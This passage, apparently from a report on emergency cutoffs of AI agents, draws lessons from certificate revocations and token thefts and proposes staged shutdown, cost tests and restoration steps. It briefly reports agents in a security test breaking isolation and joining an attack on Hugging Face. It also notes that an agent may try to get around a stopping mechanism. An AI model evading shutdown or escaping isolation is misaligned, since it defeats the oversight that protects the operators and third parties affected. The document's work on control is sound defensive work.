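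The order covered a single certificate, but within about an hour DigiCert had extended the deadline for all 83,267 to as much as 120 hours. It had also heard from operators of critical infrastructure who couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting services, according to DigiCert (2024). After DigiCert made one exception, so many other customers claimed exceptional circumstances that staff couldn't review the claims and gave up trying to identify the urgent ones. DigiCert finished revoking the certificates on 3 August and didn't meet the original deadline for any of them.

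DigiCert mostly blamed its customers' lack of automation, though some customers had also mistaken its warning email for phishing. But DigiCert had planned to refuse every request for a delay, so it had no list of customers who might deserve one. Let's Encrypt knew who had already replaced their certificates, so it could revoke more than half on time without breaking much. A company that might have to cut off many agents should decide beforehand which of them do work that can't stop suddenly, because it won't have time to judge hundreds of claims in an afternoon.

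### Platforms that can simply refuse

Apple revoked Facebook's *enterprise certificate* on 30 January 2019, without needing anyone's cooperation. Apple gives companies these certificates, which let them put their own apps on employees' iPhones without Apple approving each one. Facebook had used its certificate to distribute a data-collecting app to paid volunteers, some as young as 13, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019). Apple called this "a clear breach of their agreement" in a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019).

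Apple revoked a Facebook certificate because it objected to one app, but Facebook had used the same certificate for all its internal apps. Employees lost test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, along with apps for transport and ordering lunch. MobileSyrup (2019) reported that a Facebook vice president told staff to download the public versions instead. Apple restored the certificate by the end of the next day.

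The August 2025 revocation of Drift's tokens was closer to an agent cutoff. Drift, an AI chat product owned by Salesloft, chats with visitors on a business's website and passes the information it collects to the business's other systems, such as its customer records in Salesforce. Between 8 and 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token connecting Drift to Salesforce. They did not wait for customers to arrange an alternative, and Drift lost access to customers' Salesforce records until the customers could reconnect it.

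This stopped the thefts from Salesforce but did not end the attackers' access to other systems. On 28 August Google reported that they had also stolen tokens for Drift's other connections and had used some to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection, eight days after the first revocation. The attackers had also searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, so customers had to replace credentials unrelated to Drift. Salesloft took all of Drift offline on 5 September.

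### Plans for mass revocation

After the late revocations of 2024, Mozilla tightened its conditions for trusting certificate authorities. The authorities' contracts must now explicitly require customers to cooperate with revocation deadlines, according to Mozilla (2025). Since 1 September 2025, each authority has also had to maintain and test a mass-revocation plan, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*. An outside assessor must review the plan.

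The rest of the industry followed when CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) made mass revocation plans part of the common rules from 1 December 2025, with 29 authorities in favour, none against and Entrust abstaining. A plan has to set out what triggers it, who does what and how the authority will reach its customers. The authority must test the plan every year and use what it learns to improve it. It can keep the plan private but has to show it to its auditor, according to *Mass Revocation Plans*.

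Certificate authorities disagreed with Mozilla about how realistic the tests should be. One proposal was to revoke a sample of customers' live certificates as a drill. In the discussion *MRSP 3.0*, an authority objected that its contracts allowed it to revoke for security or compliance, but not for practice. Chrome's staff also opposed these drills. Mozilla settled for desk exercises and simulations that don't revoke active certificates, as its *CA/Responding To An Incident* sets out.

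For its 2026 drill, Let's Encrypt (2026) pretended to have missed a rule change, stopped issuing certificates on its test system and prepared to revoke the "affected" ones there. It also planned to send the programs holding them a signal to renew at once. Programs can receive this signal through ARI, an extension to ACME, the protocol many of them use to get certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt had proposed this kind of early warning after its 2020 incident. A drill on a test system is good practice for the authority's staff, but it can't show how a neglected server in a hospital would react.

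The first real uses of the plans give mixed evidence. Wayne (2026), a member of Mozilla's policy forum, reports in *EJBCA* that SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours in April 2026, and calls this a success for the plan. That is about 20 times as many as DigiCert revoked, in a fifth of the time. However, according to SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026), the fault was in a supplier's software and affected only certificates issued through ACME, an automated protocol. Most of DigiCert's customers had no automation, so automation may explain the difference more than planning does.

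HARICA, a Greek authority that serves many European universities, left a more detailed record in July 2026. Its own policy promised to remove an optional feature from new certificates by 15 June, but Chrome had postponed the change and HARICA forgot to update the policy. HARICA (2026) describes what followed:

1. A complaint arrived at 15:07 on 15 July, and staff began preparing the mass revocation 23 minutes later.
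2. On 17 July HARICA used ARI to tell customers' programs to renew.
3. The same day, it started issuing replacements to customers without ACME, reusing identity checks it already had on file.
4. On 20 July it revoked 63,525 certificates in 17 minutes, about two hours before the five days were up.

HARICA then had to revoke certificates a second time. Chrome's staff, reading the same policy, found another mismatch, which affected about 235,000 certificates. These included replacements from the first round, so CESNET had to tell Czech users to renew certificates they had just renewed (*Information on HARICA Incidents*, 2026). Checking whether replacements share a fault with the old certificates before issuing thousands of them can help avoid a second round of revocations.

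Two days before the second deadline, 71.36% of the affected web addresses had new certificates, according to an update from HARICA (2026). HARICA had asked customers to leave the work to it, but many did not, and some programs skipped their assigned renewal times. The extra requests slowed the system just as automatic replacement was due to begin, and some customers ended up with two new certificates. Staff at Munich's university of applied sciences hurriedly switched their certificate portal to Let's Encrypt, according to HM's *Revocation of certificates by HARICA* (2026).

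An authority with a plan can still miss the deadline. SHECA (2025), a Chinese authority, had only 1,391 valid certificates to revoke and said it had strictly followed its plan, but it missed the five-day limit. In the forum discussion with Wayne, HARICA's Dimitris Zacharopoulos said the requirement had led to meaningful improvements, even at authorities that already had procedures. That seems believable, though HARICA has an interest in saying so.

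### When the revocation is a mistake

On 18 April 2025 Microsoft found that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without another sign-in, when it should have logged only details about them. Microsoft invalidated the tokens as a precaution, but the procedure also generated false alerts in Entra that the users' credentials might have leaked. These alerts went out over five hours on 20 April, Easter Sunday. Many companies had set Entra to block any account with such an alert, so it locked out the affected staff. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens, and administrators could restore access by marking the users as safe.

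The companies' rules worked as intended, but the information they used was false. Even a company that had tested its rule thoroughly could have had its staff locked out, because the error began at Microsoft.

The same could happen to agents. Suppose an automated monitor checks each of 1,000 agents once an hour, and wrongly flags the agent in one check out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, it cuts off an average of 2.4 harmless agents a day, and staff can restore them. But one faulty update to the monitor, or to a feed of alerts it relies on, could flag all 1,000 in the same hour, and the monitor's usual error rate is almost no help in estimating that risk.

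A company can limit the damage from mistaken suspensions by letting the monitor suspend only, say, 20 agents in any ten minutes before it has to wait for a person. This also helps an attacker who has hijacked 500 agents, because 480 of them keep working until someone answers. If each agent takes 10 actions a minute and the wait is 15 minutes, they could take 72,000 more actions. The limit makes sense only if somebody is always on call. An automated system should also suspend agents instead of permanently revoking their credentials.

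A correct revocation order can still disable more than intended if whoever carries it out misunderstands how credentials depend on one another. In February 2026, SHECA revoked two *cross-certificates*, which let software that trusts one root certificate also trust certificates from another. This unintentionally revoked all six authorities beneath them, and SHECA could no longer issue certificates to customers. It took almost three hours after the alert to confirm the cause (SHECA, 2026). A revocation program should therefore list everything it is about to disable, and stop if that list is longer than the one in the order.

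### Who controls enforcement

One explanation for the different outcomes is that a revocation happens on time when the party that issues the credential also decides whether to accept it, and is late when outsiders have to replace their credentials first.

| Case | Deadline | Result | Who had to refuse the credential | Did others need replacements first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | None fixed | Microsoft's update came a week late in the Netherlands | Makers of browsers and operating systems | Yes, including the Dutch state |
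| Apple and Facebook, 2019 | None | Facebook's internal apps stopped the same day | Apple's own phones | Apple didn't wait |
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | Five days | 56% on time | Browsers and other software | Yes |
| DigiCert, 2024 | 24 hours | None on time, all within about five days | Browsers and other software | Yes, mostly by hand |
| Microsoft's web certificates, 2025 | Five days | Missed, with batches planned until November | Browsers and other software | Partly, though Microsoft could renew them centrally |
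| Drift, August 2025 | None | Salesforce access ended at once, other connections later | Salesforce, then Google | Nobody waited |
| SSL.com, April 2026 | 24 hours | 1.7 million on time | Browsers and other software | Yes, automatically |
| HARICA's first round, July 2026 | Five days | On time | Browsers and other software | Yes, largely automatically |

The cases up to 2024 fit well. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June 2026 also fits, because the company ran the models and could refuse requests itself. But the Apple and Salesforce cases are weaker support than they first appear, because neither company had an outside deadline to miss.

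The SSL.com and HARICA cases are evidence against the explanation. Both organizations met their deadlines, even though neither controlled the browsers and outsiders needed new certificates. They had automated most of the replacement work.

In 2025, Microsoft had to revoke about 75 million valid web certificates within five days because of a typing error in a policy document. It held the inventory, could renew certificates centrally, and found that more than 90% were no longer in use, but it still missed the deadline. Microsoft explained that revoking them all at once would create revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, which some software would be unable to process. Programs might then reject good certificates as well. Microsoft considered revoking the authorities that had issued the certificates, but had no replacements ready. It planned to revoke the certificates in weekly batches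 from 28 May to 15 November, knowing that many would expire first.

Microsoft was delayed mainly because its revocation lists couldn't handle the load, and partly because some customers were slow to install renewed certificates. Microsoft (2025) also reports that it revoked one batch of 25,000 certificates with the wrong reason attached. A wrong reason could matter a good deal for agents, because a supplier might readmit an agent whose owner has changed but not one that someone has hijacked.

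Small revocations can also be late. In January 2025 HARICA was late revoking 43 email certificates, according to dzacharo (2025), in *HARICA*. For fewer than 50 certificates, it relied on a manual task for whoever was on duty.

A commenter on Microsoft's report compared revoking certificates over a typo to recalling washing machines because of a misprint in the manual. The objection has some merit, since a revocation can hurt customers even when the certificate was never unsafe. Chrome's staff replied to a similar complaint in HARICA's case that certificate authorities should build better checks instead of asking for weaker obligations. If an authority may excuse its own harmless errors, it will probably judge most of its errors harmless, and customers will then have little reason to prepare for a revocation over a serious error.

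The evidence suggests that a revocation tends to meet its deadline when no manual work has to happen first and the revocation system can handle the volume. Controlling enforcement helps because the revoker can act without asking anyone else. It also lets the revoker cut off access itself. A certificate authority meets its deadline by declaring certificates invalid, but browsers may accept them for some time afterwards, whereas Facebook's apps stopped working.

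A model provider that deletes an agent's key is in Apple's position. It can expect the cutoff to take effect quickly, but also to disrupt any harmless programs that share the key. A manufacturer that needs a dozen suppliers to refuse its purchasing assistant is closer to DigiCert's position, unless those suppliers have agreed to act automatically.

The dangerous agent needs no replacement credential, so the reason to delay revocation is to keep harmless agents that share its credential running. If there is time, the company can follow HARICA's order and give those agents new credentials before revoking the old one. About 1,500 of HARICA's 235,000 certificates, or 0.6%, could not be replaced automatically for technical reasons, and others needed new applications. At that rate, someone would have to fix at least six of every 1,000 agents by hand. If the dangerous agent is moving money, the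 company should revoke first and accept that the other agents will stop until they get new credentials.

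## Cutting access in stages

A company that doesn't know how far a fault has spread among its agents can withdraw their access in steps, starting with the permissions that could do the most damage. It will probably have to work out the steps itself. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies the order of steps in a stop.

Researchers have proposed some general sequences of increasingly severe responses. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, starts by slowing individual tool calls, then pauses the agent, isolates it from sensitive resources and finally uses an irreversible kill switch. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also recommends matching the response to the severity of the incident, and its measures against hostile agents go as far as shutting down networks and denying the agents computing power.

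The table gives a more detailed procedure for a company with 1,000 agents. The time limits are measured from the alarm. They are starting points, which the company should adjust after rehearsals.

| Stage | Trigger | Time limit | Check before the next stage | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop issuing new credentials and sub-agents | An alarm that nobody can quickly rule out | 2 minutes | A test request for a new identity fails | New agents keep appearing |
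| Remove permissions that can do irreversible harm | The same alarm, if any agent can pay, delete, publish or change permissions | 5 minutes | Every enforcement point refuses a test payment and a test deletion | Payments or deletions still go through |
| Limit the rate of actions | The cause is unknown and agents are still working | 10 minutes | Total traffic falls to the limit | Agents switch to services without a limit |
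| Suspend the suspected version, customer or task | Evidence links the fault to a group | 30 minutes | The group's actions fall to zero and other agents behave normally | The same behaviour appears outside the group |
| Move essential work to people, an older model or another system | An agent that has stopped, or is about to, does work that can't wait | Before the work falls due | A named person confirms that the replacement is working | The backlog or error rate keeps growing |
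| Cut the rest | The fault has escaped the earlier stages, or the expected harm outweighs the disruption | At once | Proof that the agents' work has stopped | Any further action by an agent |

If essential work depends on the suspected group, staff should start moving it before they suspend the group.

Each time limit needs a default action, because people often put off a stop even when the rules require it. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to abandon all of them. If nobody has decided by the time limit, software should apply the next stage automatically, at least for the stages up to and including limits on the agent's rate of actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies, recommends automatically limiting an agent's permissions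 when it behaves unexpectedly. GitHub's *Respond to a security incident* advises treating a threat as real when in doubt, then scaling back the response as evidence allows. This works well for the early stages, because staff can undo them in minutes.

### Stopping new credentials without stopping everyone

The later stages achieve little if agents can still get new credentials. A suspended agent could return under another identity, and an agent limited to one action a minute could get around the limit by starting ten sub-agents.

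But if the company also stops renewing existing tokens, every agent will lose access as its token expires. The company should therefore keep renewing tokens for agents it already knows, without widening their permissions, and refuse all other token requests.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design that makes it easier to cut access in stages. An agent has one credential that only proves which program it is. It gets the authority to act separately, after the system evaluates the user, the company's policy and the particular request. During an alarm, the company could keep recognising its agents while granting them much less authority.

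### Removing permissions that can do irreversible harm

In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal, according to ASD (2026). The harm was small, but few people would have considered permission to edit a waiting list dangerous. A company should review its agents' permissions in advance and establish, for each one, who could restore the previous state and how long that would take.

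An agent can lose a permission in the middle of a task and keep working. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this "narrowing". At a checkpoint, the system lets the agent continue with only some of its permissions, and every later checkpoint uses the reduced set. The change must reach every place that enforces permissions. If the purchasing assistant has lost the right to pay but its token still lists that right, the payment service must refuse the payment.

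AWS does something similar with leaked keys. When it finds a customer's key in public, it attaches a "quarantine" policy to the user who owns the key but doesn't disable the key. The policy, last edited in March 2026, blocks the key from creating other keys and users, starting servers, deleting stored files and calling the AI models on Bedrock, AWS's model service. AWS says it wants to reduce the risk without disrupting customers' production work. It also opens a support case and emails the customer, who has to replace the key.

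How much disruption the quarantine causes depends on what the key was used for. An agent that uses the key to call its model through Bedrock would lose access to the model at once, while a program that only updates a database might be unaffected. The policy also blocks the key from reading stored files. It blocks writes to AWS's log service too, so a program may still be running after its log entries stop.

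The quarantine is also no substitute for replacing the key. The security company Truffle Security tested 10,616 leaked AWS keys, and 88% still worked on 10 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. Quarantined keys can still sign in by design, so this doesn't prove that the quarantine failed. But only 13.7% of the keys had a newer one issued to the same user, which suggests that most owners hadn't begun to replace them. The cloud economist Corey Quinn argues that the quarantine leaves an attacker many ways to do serious damage, though The Next Web notes that this is one expert's reading of the published policy, not a demonstrated attack.

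AWS has to list the actions it forbids, because it can't know what each customer's programs need. Anything not on the list remains possible. The manufacturer knows what its own agents need, so it can list the few actions they may take during an alarm, such as reading stock levels, and refuse everything else. It should also set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, after which it disables any restricted key that nobody has replaced.

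### Limiting the rate of actions

An agent that has lost its write permissions can still copy customer records, so a rate limit should cover reading as well. If 1,000 agents normally take 10 actions a minute each, limiting each agent to one action a minute would reduce their total actions over 20 minutes from 200,000 to 20,000. This gives investigators time with fairly little disruption, since the slowed agents still get some work done.

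A limit on the total value of orders would do more to prevent an order like the oversized steel one, which took only one request. The company should also set a combined limit for all the agents, because 1,000 agents that each stay under their own limit could still overload a small supplier.

### Suspending one group

To suspend a version, a customer or a task, the company must already have put that label on its agents' tokens. GitHub, where developers store code and run automated jobs, gradually added this kind of selectivity to its emergency controls in 2026:

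- In February, it let the owners of a large company account block sign-in for everyone but themselves while they investigated, or revoke all users' credentials. GitHub's *Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026) warned that these actions could break automated jobs.
- In June, it let them revoke all of one user's credentials, according to GitHub's *Self-service credential revocation for incident response* (2026).
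- In August, it let them choose one type of credential, for one user or the whole company. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* gives the example of deleting a user's personal access tokens, which programs use much like API keys, without touching the same user's SSH keys, which connect a computer to GitHub.

With the February controls, cutting off one leaked token would have stopped every developer's automated jobs. The August controls let a company leave most of those jobs running if it knows whose token leaked and what type it is.

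GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens* tells owners to choose the narrowest suitable response, because recovering from revoking everything could take months. Even the widest response doesn't affect installation tokens, which an app uses when it acts as itself and not for a user. An agent that runs as an app could therefore keep working after an owner had deleted every user's tokens and keys, so the owner would also have to suspend or uninstall the app.

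Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's identity, so that nobody confuses revoking an agent's access with deleting it. In a cutoff, the states could work like this:

| State | What the agent can do | What the company keeps | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet | Its owner, permitted tools and limits | Approval makes it active |
| Active | Work within its permissions | The same record, plus its current credentials and logs | Suspension or retirement |
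| Suspended | Nothing | The record and the evidence, but no working credentials | Return with fresh approval, or retirement |
| Retired | Nothing, permanently | The record, for auditors and investigators | Nothing |

The reason for revoking an agent's access should determine which state the agent is put in. Abnormal requests, a leaked credential or signs that someone has planted instructions in the agent's memory need investigation, so they are reasons to suspend it. An agent created for a single task can be retired once that task is done.

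### Moving essential work

People can take over only a small part of what agents do. If a company suspends 200 agents that each take 10 actions a minute, 2,000 actions a minute stop. Even if only 1% of those are essential and each takes a person two minutes, the company would need 40 people working without a break. It therefore has to decide beforehand which work people would take over.

An older model can handle far more, if the company has kept it ready and tested it on the same tasks. ASD recommends being able to return to a version known to behave well. The older model should have its own credentials, because revoking shared ones would stop it along with the agents it is replacing. It also shouldn't read the suspect agents' stored memory. If a malicious instruction in that memory caused the trouble, the older model might follow it too.

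Users need to know when they are getting a reduced service. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running agents that records when a system is in a reduced mode and prevents anyone from mistaking this for normal operation. Without a warning, a buyer might assume that an older model had checked a supplier's credit record when the model had no access to that record.

### When to cut everything at once

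Suppose a monitor finds agents changing suppliers' bank details for no reason. The company has 1,000 agents, 200 of which run a version released that morning, and so far every misbehaving agent is one of those 200. The repair will take six hours.

| Response | Service lost | Reduced service |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off all 1,000 agents for the six-hour repair | 6,000 agent-hours | None |
| Remove write access from all 1,000 for 30 minutes of diagnosis, then suspend the 200 for the repair | 1,200 agent-hours | 500 agent-hours |

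Even if reduced service is worth nothing, the staged cutoff loses 1,700 agent-hours, which is 4,300 fewer than a total cutoff. This slightly understates the loss from a total cutoff, because it leaves out the time that all 1,000 agents would be off during the diagnosis.

There is still a good case for cutting off everyone, because it takes a single order and nobody has to identify the right group under pressure. It is also faster, which leaves less time for harm to spread. Perez points out that a capable agent may understand the stopping mechanism and try to get around it. An agent that loses its permission to make payments after five minutes might then have 25 minutes to prepare for suspension.

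The group of suspected agents may also be too small. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in a security test found a way to communicate. According to Perez, 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suspending only the first agents seen attacking might have left hundreds of others free to continue. A single incident under unusual test conditions is weak evidence of how often faults spread between a company's agents, but it is a strong reason not to assume that agents will stay isolated.

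Two older cases that Perez describes suggest that the manufacturer should ask what the misbehaving agents have in common. In 2019 regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause. The planes shared a design, so a fault in one was likely to be in all of them. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. If all 1,000 agents use the suspect tool or memory store, they are likely to share the fault, as the planes were. If only the new version uses it, the manufacturer has less reason to assume that the other 800 are dangerous.

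The company can compare the two responses with a simple test. Let p be the chance that the fault extends beyond the suspected group, H the harm that a total cutoff would then avoid, and D the added disruption. The company should cut off everything when:

p × H > D

If an agent-hour is worth $50, the added disruption of 4,300 agent-hours costs $215,000. If p is 5%, the expected harm exceeds that cost when the harm would be more than $4.3 million, and the company should then cut off everyone. Below $4.3 million, the staged cutoff is better. For example, the expected harm is $50,000 if the harm would be $1 million, and $500,000 if it would be $10 million.

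| Chance that the fault extends beyond the group | Harm above which a total cutoff is better |
|---|---|
| 1% | $21.5 million |
| 5% | $4.3 million |
| 20% | $1.1 million |
| 50% | $430,000 |

H covers only the harm that the staged cutoff would not prevent. If the other 800 agents have already lost permission to change bank details, they can do much less damage during the diagnosis. Removing dangerous permissions quickly therefore makes a total cutoff less necessary.

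The company will usually have a good estimate of D but very poor estimates of p and H. Hardly any records exist of how often a fault in one group of agents also appears in another. If staff can say only that p is between 1% and 20%, and H between $500,000 and $20 million, the expected harm is anywhere from $5,000 to $4 million. The test is then inconclusive, but it still shows that looking for the fault among the other 800 agents is more useful than refining the estimated cost of downtime.

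They should repeat the test after 30 minutes. By then the company has already paid for the reduced service and must decide whether to stop the other 800 agents for six hours, which would cost $240,000. If investigators have found the same fault in even one of those agents, p is 100%, and any avoidable harm above $240,000 justifies the total cutoff. If they have found nothing, p should fall by an amount that depends on how thoroughly they looked.

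Expected values are also a poor guide when the worst outcome would be ruinous. The manufacturer could recover from losing $215,000 of work but perhaps not from the publication of every customer's records. When nobody can say how bad the harm could get, it is probably better to cut off every agent and restore each one when evidence shows it is harmless.

### Hospitals, payments and power

A total cutoff is harder to justify if suddenly losing an agent could hurt people. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents remind hospital staff when patients need medicine, and stopping them without warning would cause $2 million of expected harm. The added disruption rises from $215,000 to more than $2.2 million. With p at 5%, a total cutoff is worthwhile only if it would avoid more than $44.3 million of harm, instead of $4.3 million. If nurses take over those ten agents' lists before the cutoff, the threshold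 falls most of the way back to $4.3 million.

Perez compares this problem to closing a chemical plant. The running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and cutting the power may release the gas that the operators wanted to contain, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. Similarly, under US workplace law, even when a court orders people out of a dangerous workplace, those needed to close it in a "safe and orderly manner" can stay.

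Stopping a system can also remove a safeguard that nobody knew the system provided. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil stood overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Before cutting off an agent, staff should ask which safeguards depend on it and who will maintain them afterwards.

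The answers differ between services:

- **Hospitals:** Staff should take over medicine reminders and urgent test results before the agent stops. If the worry is about privacy, it may be enough to block some of the records. *AGENTSAFE* gives the example of halting unauthorised access to a patient's records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. Even a system that met this target could be late for one attempt in 1,000.
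- **Payments:** An agent that stops after taking money from one account but before crediting another leaves the payment half finished. The company should first refuse new payments, then complete or reverse those under way, and then withdraw the agent's access. If the payments themselves are fraudulent, it should freeze them where they are.
- **Power:** An operator should move the equipment to a fixed, safe setting and take manual control before the agent loses access. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* suggests that a safety-critical controller may halt when its support fails, but that is safe only if the equipment is safe without it.

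These handovers take time, and a dangerous agent can keep acting while they happen. If a hijacked agent is already giving wrong doses, staff should cut it off immediately and accept a gap in the reminders. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it didn't set a sequence for the shutdown.

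### Rehearsing on live systems

Companies should practise the whole procedure on live agents, because a copy rarely has the same forgotten dependencies. The manufacturer could pick 20 agents that do ordinary work and add a test agent that orders a part that doesn't exist. Without telling the team when it will happen, someone sets the test agent off. The team then goes through each stage and measures:

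- the time from the first false order to the decision to act;
- the time from that decision to the last action any service accepted;
- the time until people or an older model had taken over the essential work;
- the time until every harmless agent was working again;
- every service that stopped, including those missing from the company's dependency map.

The company can add the first two times to estimate how long a real agent would stay dangerous. It can also check its estimate of the disruption against the list of lost services.

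Some actions are too drastic to practise at full scale. Revoking all of a company's GitHub credentials, for example, could take months to undo, so the team should practise on one volunteer's credentials. When an agent supports patients or power supplies, staff should rehearse the handover while the agent is still running, and withdraw its access only once a person is doing the work.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a procedure works reliably. If it failed one time in four, a company would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row. Drills are also easier than emergencies, because the test agent doesn't resist. It makes sense to vary the drills, for example by holding one at night or leaving out the person who usually runs the procedure.

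### Restoring access

The 737 MAX is a good model for restoration. The US regulator set no date for its return, and each plane could fly again only after its operator had made the required corrections. An agent should similarly return when staff have evidence that the fault is gone, even if managers would prefer a fixed time. The restoration can go as follows:

1. **Return to a safe version.** Staff repair the agents or go back to the last version that behaved well. Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, an Australian government standard, calls for the ability to restore "the last known safe state". They also need to repair any memory and settings that the agent changed.
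2. **Look for ways back in.** GitHub tells its customers to search for new keys, apps and automated jobs that an attacker may have left behind. A dangerous agent could have left the same things.
3. **Issue new credentials.** Someone may have copied the old ones, and re-enabling a key would make every copy work again. Staff should wait until the revocation has finished. On GitHub, mass deletion works through users in batches and may also delete replacements created too early.
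4. **Restore low-risk permissions first.** Agents can begin by reading stock levels and drafting orders for people to approve. Next come changes that staff can easily reverse, followed by payments and deletions. The right to start sub-agents or issue credentials should come last.
5. **Add agents in groups.** This limits the damage if the repair didn't work, and avoids a surge of agents all trying to sign in together.

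If an investigation finds that the alarm was false and nobody copied the credentials, the company can re-enable them, but should do so only for the agents that finding covers. Surapani and colleagues also recommend fresh approval when an agent gains a new tool, so an agent whose repair adds one shouldn't return to service under its old approval.

The first group has to run long enough to reveal a remaining fault. Ten repaired agents that each take 10 actions a minute complete 6,000 actions in an hour. If the fault still occurred once in every 1,000 actions, staff would expect to see it about six times. If it occurred once in every 100,000, they would have only about a 6% chance of seeing it. Running all 200 agents for an hour would raise that chance to about 70%, but every agent would already be back at work. It is therefore best to limit them to reading and drafting for that hour, as long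 as the fault can occur during those tasks. A fault that occurs only when an agent makes a payment won't appear until payments resume, so the first payments should be small and a person should approve each one.

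## Who may order a cutoff, and on what terms

Someone must have the right to cut an agent off and to decide when it may return. Four parties could order a cutoff of the purchasing assistant: the manufacturer that operates it, the provider of its model, the suppliers and banks whose services it uses, and the state. They know different things about the assistant, and each could misuse the power.

| Who gives the order | What it can know | What it may miss | How it might misuse the power |
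|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The agent's task, its owner and the work that depends on it | What the agent did inside other companies' systems | Sparing a profitable agent, or shutting one down to hide its own mistake |
| The model provider | What many customers' agents ask its model to do | Whether an order for steel is reasonable | Cutting off customers whose products compete with its own |
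| A service | Every request the agent sends it | Who authorised the agent, and how it behaves elsewhere | Shutting out rivals' agents |
| The state | Incident reports from many companies, and secret intelligence | How a particular agent normally behaves | Punishing a company or a group of users it dislikes |

Perez points out that banks, hospitals and airlines often notice a fault before the model's provider does, but they can't inspect the model to find the cause. The provider knows the most about the model but also has the most to lose from stopping it. Regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to test models, so they rely largely on what the provider tells them. It therefore makes sense to let each party quickly cut off what it controls, and to require more evidence before one party can make the others act.

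### Agreeing on revocation in a contract

Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle in advance who may cut off an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose putting the terms in a contract that software can enforce. A registry names the person or company responsible for each agent, and a checkpoint at each company tests the agent's requests against the contract. Revocation goes as follows:

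1. A trigger occurs, such as a breach of contract, an instruction from the person responsible, or the agent copying itself without registering the copy.
2. The system waits for any notice period, or time to fix the breach, that the contract allows for that trigger.
3. It cancels the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, so the sub-agents lose their authority too.
4. Other companies' checkpoints receive the revocation and refuse the agent.

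The contract can also allow the parties to narrow an agent's permissions rather than end them where ending them would cause a serious loss. The parties should choose the waiting periods carefully. A week to correct a late report is reasonable, but a week to correct unauthorised payments would leave the agent free to make more.

Revoking a credential may not release the manufacturer from deals its agent makes afterwards. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with it in good faith, without knowing that the authority has ended. If the manufacturer revokes the assistant's authority at 10:15 and a supplier that hasn't heard accepts an order at 10:20, the manufacturer may still have to pay. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the contract should treat a recorded revocation as notice and settle who bears the loss in the meantime.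 Those terms would bind only the parties to the contract. Legislation would determine whether a registry entry gives notice to anyone else.

The design also does little to stop agents outside the system, since only participating companies would turn away an unregistered copy. The paper lists empirical validation as an open question, so there is no evidence yet of how well the system would work in practice.

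### When a service shuts out a rival's agent

A service can use safety as a pretext for excluding an agent that threatens its business. If the steel supplier sells its own purchasing agent, for example, it has a reason to find faults in the manufacturer's agent.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study who should control an agent that works inside a user's account. They use Amazon's dispute with Perplexity to model shopping agents and WeChat's dispute with Doubao to model agents in private messaging. A shopping agent saves the user time but may bypass advertising and weaken fraud detection. A messaging agent also reads messages from people who never agreed to it.

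In Zhang and Xu's economic model, a platform that can block any agent discourages investment, because users and agent makers know it could shut them out after they have spent the money. If users have an unconditional right to bring in agents, investment recovers, but the agents' makers don't bear all the costs of unsafe behaviour. They favour *certified delegation*, under which the platform must admit any agent that meets a published safety standard and may refuse one that doesn't.

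Platform control reduced investment by agent makers in all 14 variants of the model, and certification gave the best overall result in 13. The researchers chose the values in these simulations, so the results show that the argument holds under a range of assumptions, but they aren't evidence that Amazon or WeChat acted to exclude a rival.

A platform that certifies agents knows its own systems best but may favour its own agent, while a government may be too slow to keep up with new models. Zhang and Xu see advantages in independent auditors under public oversight, especially where the platform competes with the agents it judges.

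Courts can take years to resolve disputes over blocked access. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that used software to collect data from its site, and hiQ won a temporary order against the block. According to Perez, a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on such collection more than five years after the dispute began, and hiQ agreed to stop. A manufacturer whose assistant loses access to a supplier needs an answer within days, so a review procedure in the supply contract would probably help it more than a right to sue.

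### The AI Kill Switch Act

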